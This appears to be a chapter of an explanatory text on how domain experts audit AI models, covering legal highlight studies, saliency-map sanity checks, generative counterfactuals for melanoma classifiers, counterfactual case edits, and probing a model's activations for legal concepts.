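- MaRC learns a mask over the text. It searches for passages that preserve the prediction on their own and weaken it when they are missing, while keeping the total short and favouring connected stretches over scattered words.

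Expert A, a lawyer, read only the facts of ten cases, five under Article 6 (fair trial) and five under Article 8 (private and family life). Expert A knew that the Court had found a violation of the article and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B, also a lawyer, then received only the passages highlighted by Expert A and by each of the two methods, 30 documents in all. For each document, Expert B judged whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. Neither lawyer knew the cases beforehand.

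Four legal experts wrote the instructions for Expert B, using twelve pilot decisions. They labelled three decisions independently, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated the process with four, two and three more. They also tried judging each highlight separately. In five trial cases, the majority found that 13 of 159 highlights from MaRC and 8 of 170 from ISR supported the outcome. The team dropped this criterion because a single highlight conveyed so little. Other audits that ask experts to judge highlights one at a time may have the same problem.

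| Source of highlights | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | F1 on highlights alone | F1 with highlights removed | Cases failing both of Expert B's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 | not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had the best normalized scores of the methods tested, yet in seven of ten cases its highlights neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to establish one. Many of the highlights were broken snippets. Expert B received nouns without verbs, phrases such as "stated that, based", pieces of dates and strings of file numbers. ISR extracted 25 fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a Moscow flat, and Expert B dismissed them as random words. In other cases the highlight stopped just before the term that gave the passage its legal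 meaning. Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the sequence of events intact. Those passages were much more sufficient than MaRC's, although they were shorter in total (3,959 tokens against 5,183).

The model may depend on scraps of text with no legal meaning, or it may depend on meaningful passages that the extraction methods cut into snippets. The study cannot fully distinguish between these explanations. ISR's highlights averaged under 13 tokens, and Expert B could not see the surrounding sentences. An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by showing each highlight within its full paragraph, but the expert may then supply a justification from the context.

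The faithfulness of the highlights is also less certain than MaRC's two best scores suggest. Removing random passages reduced the model's F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, and removing ISR's highlights instead reduced it to 0.52, so much of the fall may come from damaging the text. In another test, the researchers removed the same share of tokens for every method, so that long highlights had no advantage, and then retrained the model. ISR did better than MaRC, and raw attention weights, numbers the model uses to combine parts of the text, did better than both.

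Seven failures in ten cases are compatible with a true failure rate of about 35% to 93%. Namazov and colleagues cite cost as the reason for the small sample. The work cost thousands of euros, and each annotator needed about an hour per decision in the training round.

They therefore tested whether language models could replace Expert B. Three open-weight models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2) judged the same 30 documents. The highest agreement with Expert B was a kappa of 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71), for Llama on sufficiency. Gemma's agreement without examples was slightly worse than chance. When the researchers added examples of Expert B's verdicts, Gemma improved but Llama got worse. Newer models may do better, but a team would still need human verdicts to check them against.

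### Earlier comparisons with lawyers and judges

The mislabelled cases in the 2019 dataset had already caused model errors that lawyers could trace. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues noticed in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) that almost every inadmissible case began with the same formula, giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, this information was in a separate section that the dataset omitted. The word "represented" therefore strongly predicted the outcome, although it had no bearing on whether anyone's rights had been violated. When the researchers inserted the word into the facts of a case with a violation, the models' prediction flipped.

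Paragraph numbers were another shortcut. They were lower in inadmissible cases because no procedural section came before the facts. A model trained with the numbers had a macro-averaged F1 of about 81%, which fell to 51% on test cases without them.

To find such clues, the researchers fitted very simple models to the words of each case and listed the words that predicted the outcome. An expert on the Court sorted the list into legally relevant words and distractors. This takes far less of a lawyer's time than marking up whole judgments. The researchers then trained the main model so that the distractors, the country concerned and the length of the text were hard to recover from its internal numbers.

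They measured the effect by scoring paragraphs with integrated gradients. For instance, if the expert had marked eight paragraphs as relevant, they took the model's eight highest-scoring paragraphs and counted how many matched. When predicting whether the Court had found any violation, the share of matches on test cases was 28% for random paragraphs, 30% for the original model and 34% for the model with all the corrections. When predicting which articles the Court had found violated, the shares were 37%, 40% and 46%. The corrections barely reduced accuracy. But more than half the top paragraphs were still unmarked by the expert, and each comparison used only 50 cases.

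In *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, Paul and Goyal (2022) compared the attention weights of five models with the passages that five Indian legal experts had marked as decisive in 56 court documents. For each part of a document, they compared the model's attention weight with the share of the marked text that fell there. The most accurate model (F1 of 83.1%) was not the closest to the experts, and one that scored 82.4% was the furthest from them, behind even a model that scored 78.2%. Attention weights are weaker evidence than attribution scores, however, because a model can give a passage a high weight without that passage having much effect on the output.

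Lawyers argue from precedents as well as from facts, so Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, attributed predictions to earlier cases in the training data. The direct way to measure a training case's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how a prediction changes. That would take about 8,000 retrainings, one for each training case, so they used an approximation called influence functions, which estimates how a prediction would change if one training case were given slightly more weight.

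They compared these influences with the precedents relevant to each judgment. The highest correlation was 0.18, under a broad definition that counted every earlier case with the same claims and positive outcome as relevant. For the cases that judges cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013. The models did particularly badly at distinguishing a precedent, which means explaining why an apparently similar case should come out differently.

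More accurate models again did not show better alignment. The most accurate model (F1 of 0.68) had an overall correlation of 0.085 with precedent, while the least accurate (F1 of 0.64) had a correlation of 0.137. Four models with such similar accuracy are too few to establish a trend, but the result undermines the assumption that a more accurate model must reason more like a judge. All these legal studies used small language models of a kind introduced in 2018, and none tested the far larger models that lawyers now use.

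### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers can check a heat map of an X-ray by comparing it with a radiologist's outline of the abnormality. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) did this for seven heat-map methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They also measured how well other radiologists reproduced the reference outlines, as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Compared with the radiologists, Grad-CAM did worst on small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. Its maps were more accurate when the model was more confident.

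Grad-CAM builds its heat map from a late layer of the model, which may divide the whole film into a grid as coarse as seven squares by seven. The software then smooths this grid into patches of colour. A patch that size can indicate an enlarged heart but cannot follow the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. A radiologist should therefore not infer from a blurred map that the model used an equally broad region.

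A poor match between a heat map and a radiologist's outline is ambiguous. If a pneumothorax model depends on the chest drain, a faithful map will highlight the drain and score badly against an outline of the trapped air. A map that always coloured the usual site of a disease would score well but reveal nothing about the model. Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines therefore measures plausibility, or how far a map helps someone find an abnormality. Testing whether a map is faithful requires changing the model or the input.

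### Scrambling the model

The scrambled-model control comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who scrambled a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and drew a new map at each stage. They also trained a second network on images with shuffled labels, so it could memorise the wrong labels but could not learn any real connection between image and label. A map that explains what the trained network has learned should change greatly in either test. In their medical example, a map that stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

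The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the score back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were scrambled, and so did a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture without any model or training data. On an X-ray, such a filter would trace the ribs, the heart and the edge of the lung, and the result could look like a careful reading of the film.

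Integrated gradients had mixed results because its last step multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. Even if the gradients are noise, the product still contains the outline of the picture. In one example, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers. However, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the scrambling began. An expert should therefore ask for a map that shows positive and negative scores in different colours, since a map of absolute sizes hides the changes in sign.

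*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the task and the images. Its experiments used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as plain gradients did, because the maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. The results probably changed because a photograph with a single central object gives any method little else to highlight. An auditor therefore needs to run the test on the actual model with films from the hospital, rather than choose a method from a published list of passes and failures.

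Researchers still use the test for new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its image classifier changed greatly after scrambling, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The test can't show that, because a method that turned the network's parameters into an arbitrary pattern of dots would also produce a new map after every change. Passing the test only rules out maps that don't depend on the parameters.

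### A location is not a reason

Suppose a map has passed its controls and highlights the upper right of the chest on the film with the pneumothorax. That area contains the edge of the lung, but also the dark trapped air, parts of several ribs and perhaps the drain. The map gives each location a single number, so the radiologist cannot tell from it which of these the model used, or whether it used shape, brightness or texture. The radiologist has to supply that interpretation. Finding out whether this leads doctors to accept wrong outputs requires experiments with doctors.

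Highlighted words carry the same risk, even though their meaning seems obvious. If a heat map for a fair-trial model shades the word "represented", a lawyer may conclude that the model's output depends on whether the applicant had a lawyer. In the models that T.Y.S.S and colleagues examined, the word affected the output because of where the Court's staff put a standard sentence. Only someone who knew how the documents were written could have guessed this from the shading.

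Software also rescales each map so that its strongest score gets the brightest colour. Adebayo and colleagues did this and acknowledged that it hides the total of the integrated-gradients scores. After rescaling, a region that raised the probability by 0.60 on one film can look as bright as a region that raised it by 0.02 on another, so the expert should ask for the unscaled scores. Heat maps also can't highlight influences that have no location, such as the overall contrast that a particular scanner gives its images.

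Attribution also fails to show how pieces of evidence combine, which matters in law. In the example of the slow proceedings, either fact was enough for a violation, and integrated gradients gave each of them 0.5. A different model might predict a violation only if both facts are present. Its score would be the product of the two inputs, so as they fade in together, the gradient for each would rise evenly from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. The highlights would be identical, although the first model applies an "or" and the second an "and". Deleting one fact from the text would distinguish the models, since the first model's score would stay at 1 and the second's would fall to 0.

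## Comparing altered versions of a case

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. An expert can often work that out by comparing two versions of the same case. If a dermatologist compares two versions of a mole image, one that the model classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant, the differences between them are candidates for what the model relies on. The dermatologist can describe these differences in ordinary clinical terms, such as a darker centre or more colours.

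An expert can compare an X-ray with a copy in which the chest drain has been erased, but only if someone already suspects that the drain affects the model's output. To find unsuspected cues, engineers can train a second network, called a generator, to alter an image until the model's output flips, without specifying what to change.

### How the generator works

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five melanoma classifiers this way in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. Their generator is an improved version of a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration.

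Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's score for an image *x*, from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant). The team divided this scale into ten equal bands, numbered 0 to 9. The generator *G* receives an image and the number *c* of a band, and learns to meet three requirements:

1. The new image scores near the middle of the requested band: *f*(*G*(*x*, *c*)) ≈ *c*/10 + 0.05.
2. The new image looks real. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from photographs, and the generator learns to fool it.
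3. The generator can undo the change. If it moves an image to another band *c*′ and then back to its original band *c*, the result should resemble the original: *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*′), *c*) ≈ *x*. This discourages it from simply drawing a different lesion.

For example, one of the classifiers gave a lesion a score of 0.82. The generator produced a "benign" version that scored 0.08 and a "malignant" version that scored 0.94. The two versions differed in the lesion's pigmentation and in small dots on the surrounding skin.

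The engineer decides how strictly to enforce the third requirement. DeGrave and colleagues lowered its weight from 100 to 3, judging by eye, so that a person could see the differences but the versions still resembled the original. The size of a visible change therefore depends partly on this setting.

They also corrected a flaw in the original method, whose discriminator compared each generated "malignant" image only with real images that the classifier labeled malignant. If many of those happened to show a ruler, the generator would learn to draw rulers, even if the classifier didn't use them. The new discriminator compares generated images with real images of every kind, so adding a ruler doesn't help the generator unless it changes the classifier's score.

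A generator can still leave marks of its own. If it slightly blurs every image it produces, a dermatologist who compared a generated image with the original photograph might conclude that the classifier responds to blur. The dermatologists in this audit instead compared the benign version with the malignant one. Both had passed through the generator, so both would be blurred and the blur would not count as a difference. A flaw that appears only when the generator pushes an image towards "malignant" could still mislead them.

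### Five classifiers and two dermatologists

The audit covered two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), and three academic classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known classifier that its developers said performed at the level of dermatologists. ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of a system that later received the CE mark for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition.

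The researchers used two sets of images, both limited to melanomas and harmless lesions that look like them. One contained 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The other contained 889 ordinary photographs from online dermatology atlases. The team trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image set. Training each one took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

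Before detailed review, the team discarded pairs whose two versions did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold. Two dermatologists then rejected images with visible artefacts, such as marks resembling water droplets. To compare the classifiers on the same lesions, the team kept a lesion only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 lesions from the photographs, and the team took 100 from the dermoscopic set, for a total of 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The screening made the pairs easier to interpret but limits the findings to lesions that the generators could alter cleanly.

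The same two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, annotated the pairs independently. The software shuffled the classifiers and the lesions, and put the malignant version on the left or right at random. For each pair, the dermatologists first chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then recorded what differed and which image showed it more prominently.

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in free text. The team grouped these descriptions into standard terms, which the dermatologists could select for the remaining pairs while adding anything new. A checklist taken from melanoma guidelines would not have included the colour of the light. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

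### What the dermatologists found

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both image sets, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The darker lesion was nearly always in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type not in its training data. The surrounding skin and the colour of the image also affected the classifiers' outputs, sometimes in opposite directions for different classifiers.

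| Difference between the versions | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network in the lesion | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in melanoma guidelines, but may indicate sun damage |
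| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on photographs | Not an established sign |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on photographs | Not an established sign |
| Pinker image | Towards benign for DeepDerm and malignant for Scanoma | No, it probably reflects lighting or camera settings |

A heat map would probably have missed most of these cues. In *More than skin deep*, a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, co-author Su-In Lee explains that the relevant attributes of skin are overlapping textures and tones.

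The pairs also helped to explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. In another case, ModelDerm missed a melanoma. The generator had to lighten the lesion, redden it and remove hair from the surrounding skin to make ModelDerm classify it as malignant. Dermatologists do not normally find a lighter lesion more suspicious, so here the classifier was using a relevant attribute in the wrong direction.

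It is uncertain how hair became a cue. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and co-author, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair made a malignant result more likely in some photographs, but in dermoscopic images it usually made one less likely. The pairs show that hair differed between the versions, but an auditor would need the training data to find out why a classifier learned to use it.

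Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a separate set of 282 images that included diverse skin tones and rarer conditions.

### Checking the findings by recolouring

A generator usually changes several things at once, so a pair in which the malignant version is darker, pinker and less hairy doesn't show that each change affected the score. Requiring the changes to move the score makes it more likely that each one had an effect, but does not prove it. The best test is to alter one attribute alone. This was impossible for most attributes. For example, no available technique could reliably add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

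To test how colour affected the classifiers, DeGrave and colleagues converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to a format that stores brightness separately from colour, shifted only the colour values, and ran the classifiers again. The results matched the dermatologists' notes. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores, while Scanoma gave them higher ones. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, enough to turn some borderline malignant results benign. A different lamp or camera setting could have a similar effect.

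The test also showed that how often a difference appears does not measure how much it affects a model. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs, but recolouring affected DeepDerm the most. An auditor can use the notes to identify a cue and its direction, but needs a controlled edit to measure its effect. For the cues that the team could not edit separately, the evidence depends on the generator. That evidence is stronger because the team retrained generators from scratch and the new pairs differed in the same attributes.

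### What the generator and the reviewers can miss

The most serious ambiguity concerned skin colour. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, particularly those made for SIIM-ISIC, a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The classifier may treat dark skin as a sign of cancer, or it may respond to dim lighting. Both darken the image, and nothing required the generator to keep them separate. The preprint presented the finding as insight into how bias against darker skin might arise. DeGrave (2024) was more cautious in his doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. The team had tried to separate the two explanations by changing image brightness, but the results varied considerably with the method used. Even a response to lighting alone could affect patients unequally, because camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for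 light skin.

An attribute's absence from the notes is weak evidence that a classifier ignores it. DeGrave suspects that the generators rarely changed the size of a lesion, because a similar type of network has difficulty with large changes of shape. If so, the dermatologists had little chance to note differences in size. The images rarely included features such as sutures, so the audit reveals little about those either. It also does not show how attributes combine, for instance whether a pink tint matters only when the lesion is dark.

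Reviewers can also record only what they can see and name. Some networks predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, a task ophthalmologists find hard, and researchers have only partly explained how. If a skin classifier used a cue like that, dermatologists could look at it without recording it. Training also affects what reviewers record, since a dermoscopy specialist may concentrate on the patterns that specialists learn to look for. The two dermatologists typically agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared.

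The method also requires the complete model, because engineers train the generator by tracing how changes to the image affect the score. The team extracted the two apps' models from their installation files. Developers of other prominent systems refused to share theirs. ModelDerm's developers withheld the latest version because they planned to commercialise it, so the findings apply to the 2018 version and may not apply to the product with the CE mark.

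Other groups have since extended the approach. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a similar framework at Google, in which a panel of experts from several disciplines interprets the changes. Newer generators often use diffusion, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applies it to microscope slides of tumours. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. Realistic images spare the reviewer from artefacts, but they can still contain changes that the classifier doesn't use, so engineers need to test individual changes.

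### Editing a written case

When the case is written as text, an expert can write the altered versions by hand and needs only query access to test them. The expert first changes one decisive fact while keeping the wording as close as possible to the original, then rewords the original without changing that fact. If the model reasons correctly about the case, its answer should change after the first edit and stay the same after the second.

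Trade-secret disputes provide a good example. Researchers who study them often break a case into factors, which are recurring facts that favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) lists 26, including one that favours the plaintiff if the plaintiff adopted concrete security measures. The rationale, according to *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), is that the plaintiff took reasonable steps to protect its property. It therefore matters who took the measures. Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether this factor is present in each of four invented passages:

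| Version | Passage | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The plaintiff kept the formula on an encrypted server and gave the password to two employees. | Yes |
| Fact changed, wording kept | The defendant kept the formula on an encrypted server and gave the password to two employees. | No |
| Wording changed, fact kept | The plaintiff scrambled the file containing the formula, and only two of its staff could unlock it. | Yes |
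| Both changed | The defendant scrambled the file containing the formula, and only two of its staff could unlock it. | No |

A model that relies on words such as "encrypted" and "password" would output yes, yes, no, no for the four passages. It would be right about the first and last, so a test that used only those two would not reveal its reliance on keywords.

The lawyer also has to check that the edit changes the correct answer. If the plaintiff had required the defendant to encrypt the formula before handing it over, a court might treat the encryption as the plaintiff's own precaution. So the rest of the passage must rule this out and mention no other precautions by the plaintiff. The lawyer should also ask the model about the factor before asking who wins, because the plaintiff could lack security measures and still win on other grounds.

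Several recent projects have written rules for such edits. *PROSE* (2026) instructs a language model to turn a guilty defendant's case into an innocent one by changing a single element of the offence. The model must replace any sentence that contradicts the change and may not add another defence, such as self-defence or mental disorder. If the defendant committed the crime repeatedly, the change has to cover every act that could support the charge. If a lawyer edited only the first of three thefts, the correct verdict would still be guilty, and the lawyer might wrongly blame the audited model for not changing its answer.

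A small detail can decide a medical diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) includes a pair of cases that have identical symptoms but differ in one item of the patient's history, which is a collapsed lung in the first case and a blood clot in a deep vein in the second. The second history would make a physician worry more about a clot in the lungs. For *MamaBench* (2026), three specialists in maternal and child health wrote cases in the patient's or parent's own words, then changed as few details as possible to produce a different diagnosis. They varied symptoms, severity, risk factors, timing and accompanying illnesses. The benchmark counts a model as fixated if it diagnoses the original correctly but doesn't update its diagnosis after the change.

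Having the model write its own edits takes less work but tests something different. In one example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to alter a question about a heparin dose so that the answer became 3,000 units instead of 1,500. It doubled the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg and then gave the new answer. This shows that the model can connect weight with dose when it is given the target answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model would account for a weight that somebody else had changed.

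### Scoring the changed answers

Auditors need to check what the answer changes to as well as how often it changes, because a model that answered at random would often change its answer but would reach the right one only by chance. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which edits a model's written reasoning rather than the case, tests whether the answer moved to the value that the edit implies. An unchanged answer can also be correct, as with the swapped legal authorities. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone, and a lawyer might have chosen the same holding from that text.

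Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, tested legal models with changes that should alter the outcome and changes that should not. They built a set of 8,000 short criminal cases in Chinese and asked models to name the statutes that applied. Edits that should matter included changes to the defendant's intent, the amount of money involved and the presence of an exception such as self-defence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer after such edits and 0.69 for naming the correct statutes. The second score is more informative because the first counts any new answer, right or wrong.

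Offences with similar facts, such as theft and fraud, were harder. When one or more statutes from such a group applied, GPT-5.2 selected exactly the right ones 59% of the time. Prompting it to reason step by step lowered this to 56%. GPT-5.2 was much more likely to omit an applicable statute than to pick a similar but wrong one. Chen and colleagues also built a system around GPT-5.2 that translates statutes into logical conditions and uses a separate program to check whether the facts satisfy them. This system reached 89% on the same test, although the same team designed the test.

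Stability was far worse. Chen and colleagues tested it by adding material that should have made no difference, such as a misleading reference to an inapplicable law, an irrelevant expert opinion or an instruction demanding a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer as before in only 6% of cases, and their own system did so in 26%. The additions were meant to mislead the models, so the figures don't show how often an innocent rewording would change the answer. The measure is also strict, since an answer that added one statute to an otherwise unchanged list would presumably count as a change.

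### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Language models sometimes change their answers after even trivial rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, demonstrated this with 919 medical exam questions and the model DeepSeek-R1. When they changed the patient's gender, the answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased a sentence, it changed in 14.1% of cases, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 14.9% rate alone therefore does not show that gender influences the model's diagnoses.

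Every edit changes both a fact and some words, so an auditor needs to know how much the change in wording alone affects the answer. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the edit with paraphrases that alter about as many words, because larger rewordings should change more answers. Suppose that naming the defendant instead of the plaintiff as the party that took security measures changes a model's answer in 40 of 100 trade-secret passages. If paraphrases of similar length change the answer in 35, the party's identity had little effect. If they change it in 5, the party's identity affected the answer in roughly a third of the passages.

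Researchers had earlier reported that the patient's gender and the style of writing influenced models' treatment decisions more than they influenced doctors' decisions. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed the data and compared these effects with that of a harmless rewording, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect. Their method can detect real bias, since it found a clear effect of gender when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

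They also found that comparing the model's probabilities for each case detected effects much more reliably than counting changed answers.

Experts also have to confirm that a rewording leaves the case unchanged. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tested how the tone of a patient's case affected models' triage advice, did this by excluding cases in which the new wording had changed the clinicians' majority verdict. In the remaining cases, colourful language still reduced the accuracy of a Qwen model on one task from 78.5% to 67.1%. An uncertain tone reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on another task from 96.0% to 86.6%. The models were therefore responding to the writing and not to the patient's condition. The paraphrase comparison is needed to determine whether they were sensitive to those tones in particular or would have done as badly after any rewording of similar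 length.

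## Testing whether a model represents and uses a professional concept

Editing a passage tests one fact in one wording. A lawyer may ask more broadly whether a model has an internal signal for "the plaintiff took security measures" that appears in passages about passwords, locked cabinets or guards. To find out, engineers train a probe to look for that signal in the model's activations.

### From a definition to a probe

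The lawyer first turns the definition into labelled examples, marking passages positive if the plaintiff took concrete precautions and negative if it did not. The choice of negatives largely determines what the probe learns. If the negatives were all weather reports, a probe could separate the two groups by detecting business vocabulary. Good negatives resemble the positives in everything except the concept. For example, the defendant might encrypt its own files, or the plaintiff might buy locks and never fit them. As with the written lists of grounds, a second lawyer should label a sample independently.

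The engineer then runs the model on each passage and records the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the computation. A language model produces a list of activations for every token, and engineers often average these into a single list, *a*, for the whole passage. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

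Here *w* is the list of weights, *w*·*a* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and *b* is a constant. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the probe's weights were 1.5, −0.4 and 0.8, with *b* = −1.0. The total would be 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. Training the probe adjusts the weights and the constant to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

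Real layers have thousands of activations, so a probe can fit a few hundred training passages by coincidence. The engineer therefore tests it on passages it was not trained on. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a passage with the concept higher than one without it.

### Twenty-six trade-secret factors

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Li Zhang and Kevin Ashley trained probes for all 26 trade-secret factors in three small open-weight models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. Real cases usually involve several factors at once, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write short passages that each illustrated a single factor. A second model labelled the passages against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. A blind human check agreed with the labels on 217 of 220 passages.

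The probes were trained on about half of the passages and tested on the rest, where they reached an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor in every model at the best of three layers. A classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words, with no language model, also scored near-perfectly, so the wording alone was enough to identify the factors. For example, three of the four sample passages the paper prints for the "no security measures" factor mention a shared drive with no access controls. The probes' scores are therefore weak evidence that the models represent the legal concepts.

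The probes therefore show that the models' activations for a passage contain information about the factor, but not that the models separate the legal concept from its usual wording. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and suggest testing the probes on passages that change the legal facts rather than the wording. The four passages about the encrypted server would suit this test because they vary the party and the wording separately.

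They also tested how well a single sparse-autoencoder feature could replace the full probe, since a lawyer can inspect one feature more easily than thousands of weights. For each factor, they chose the feature whose activity best separated the training passages. At the best layer, these features had AUCs of 0.86 to 1.00. For comparison, sets of five random features averaged only 0.53 to 0.58 at the middle layer.

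Some factors shared a feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 at layer 7 was the best single indicator both that the information could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant had reverse-engineered it. A defendant who bribed an employee for a formula that anyone could have worked out from the product can claim only the first. The feature presumably responds to reverse engineering as a topic, so a lawyer who took its activity to mean that the defendant had reverse-engineered the formula would misread the bribery case.

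A high AUC can hide this confusion. Passages about the mere possibility made up only about 3% or 4% of the negatives for actual reverse engineering, so a feature that could not distinguish the two facts at all would lose only about 0.02 of AUC. Feature 20148 still scored 0.951. The full probe scored at least 0.998, so it must have separated most of these passages, whether by their legal content or their wording. An auditor who cares about a fine distinction should calculate a separate AUC using only the negatives that are easily confused with the positives.

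### From a score to an alarm

A law firm that wants to flag passages automatically has to choose a threshold for the probe's score, and the base-rate arithmetic of screening tests applies again. Suppose that at that threshold the probe flags 90% of the passages that contain a factor (its sensitivity) and ignores 95% of those that do not (its specificity). If 5% of passages contain the factor, 1,000 passages include 50 with it and 950 without.

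| | Factor present | Factor absent |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 50 | 950 |
| Flagged | 45 | 47.5 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 902.5 |

The probe raises 92.5 alarms on average, of which 47.5 (51%) are false. AUC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common the factor is. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity stayed the same, only 17% of the alarms would be false. The lawyer should therefore ask for the counts at the threshold the firm will use, measured on real case files. Zhang and Ashley report only AUCs and say that results at fixed thresholds would be a useful addition.

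### Why a readable concept may be unused

Even a probe that detects a concept perfectly does not show that the model's output depends on that concept. Imagine a pneumothorax model whose last layer has two activations. One, *e*, tracks the edge of the collapsed lung, and the other, *d*, tracks the chest drain. A probe can detect the drain perfectly from *d*. But the model's score is 3*e*, so setting *d* to zero leaves the score unchanged.

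Real networks can carry unused information because training rewards correct outputs and does not necessarily remove information that doesn't affect them. A language model also learns to continue many kinds of text, so it may carry information about a passage that matters for one question but not another.

The radiologist could also make the opposite error and conclude that the model uses the drain when it does not. Drains and pneumothoraces usually appear together, so a probe trained to find drains might put some of its weight on *e*. If an engineer then changed the activations along the probe's direction, the score would change even if the model did not use the drain. Testing for use therefore requires an intervention and a check that it changed the intended concept.

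### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the probe into a test of sensitivity. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, which they call a concept activation vector. For each image in a class, they calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the model's score for the class:

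*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

Here *a* is the list of activations for image *x*, *h* is the class score calculated from those activations, ∇*h* is its gradient and *v* is the concept vector. The method's summary score, called TCAV, is the fraction of images in the class for which *S*(*x*) is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score for 90% of the images. TCAV does not measure the size of that increase.

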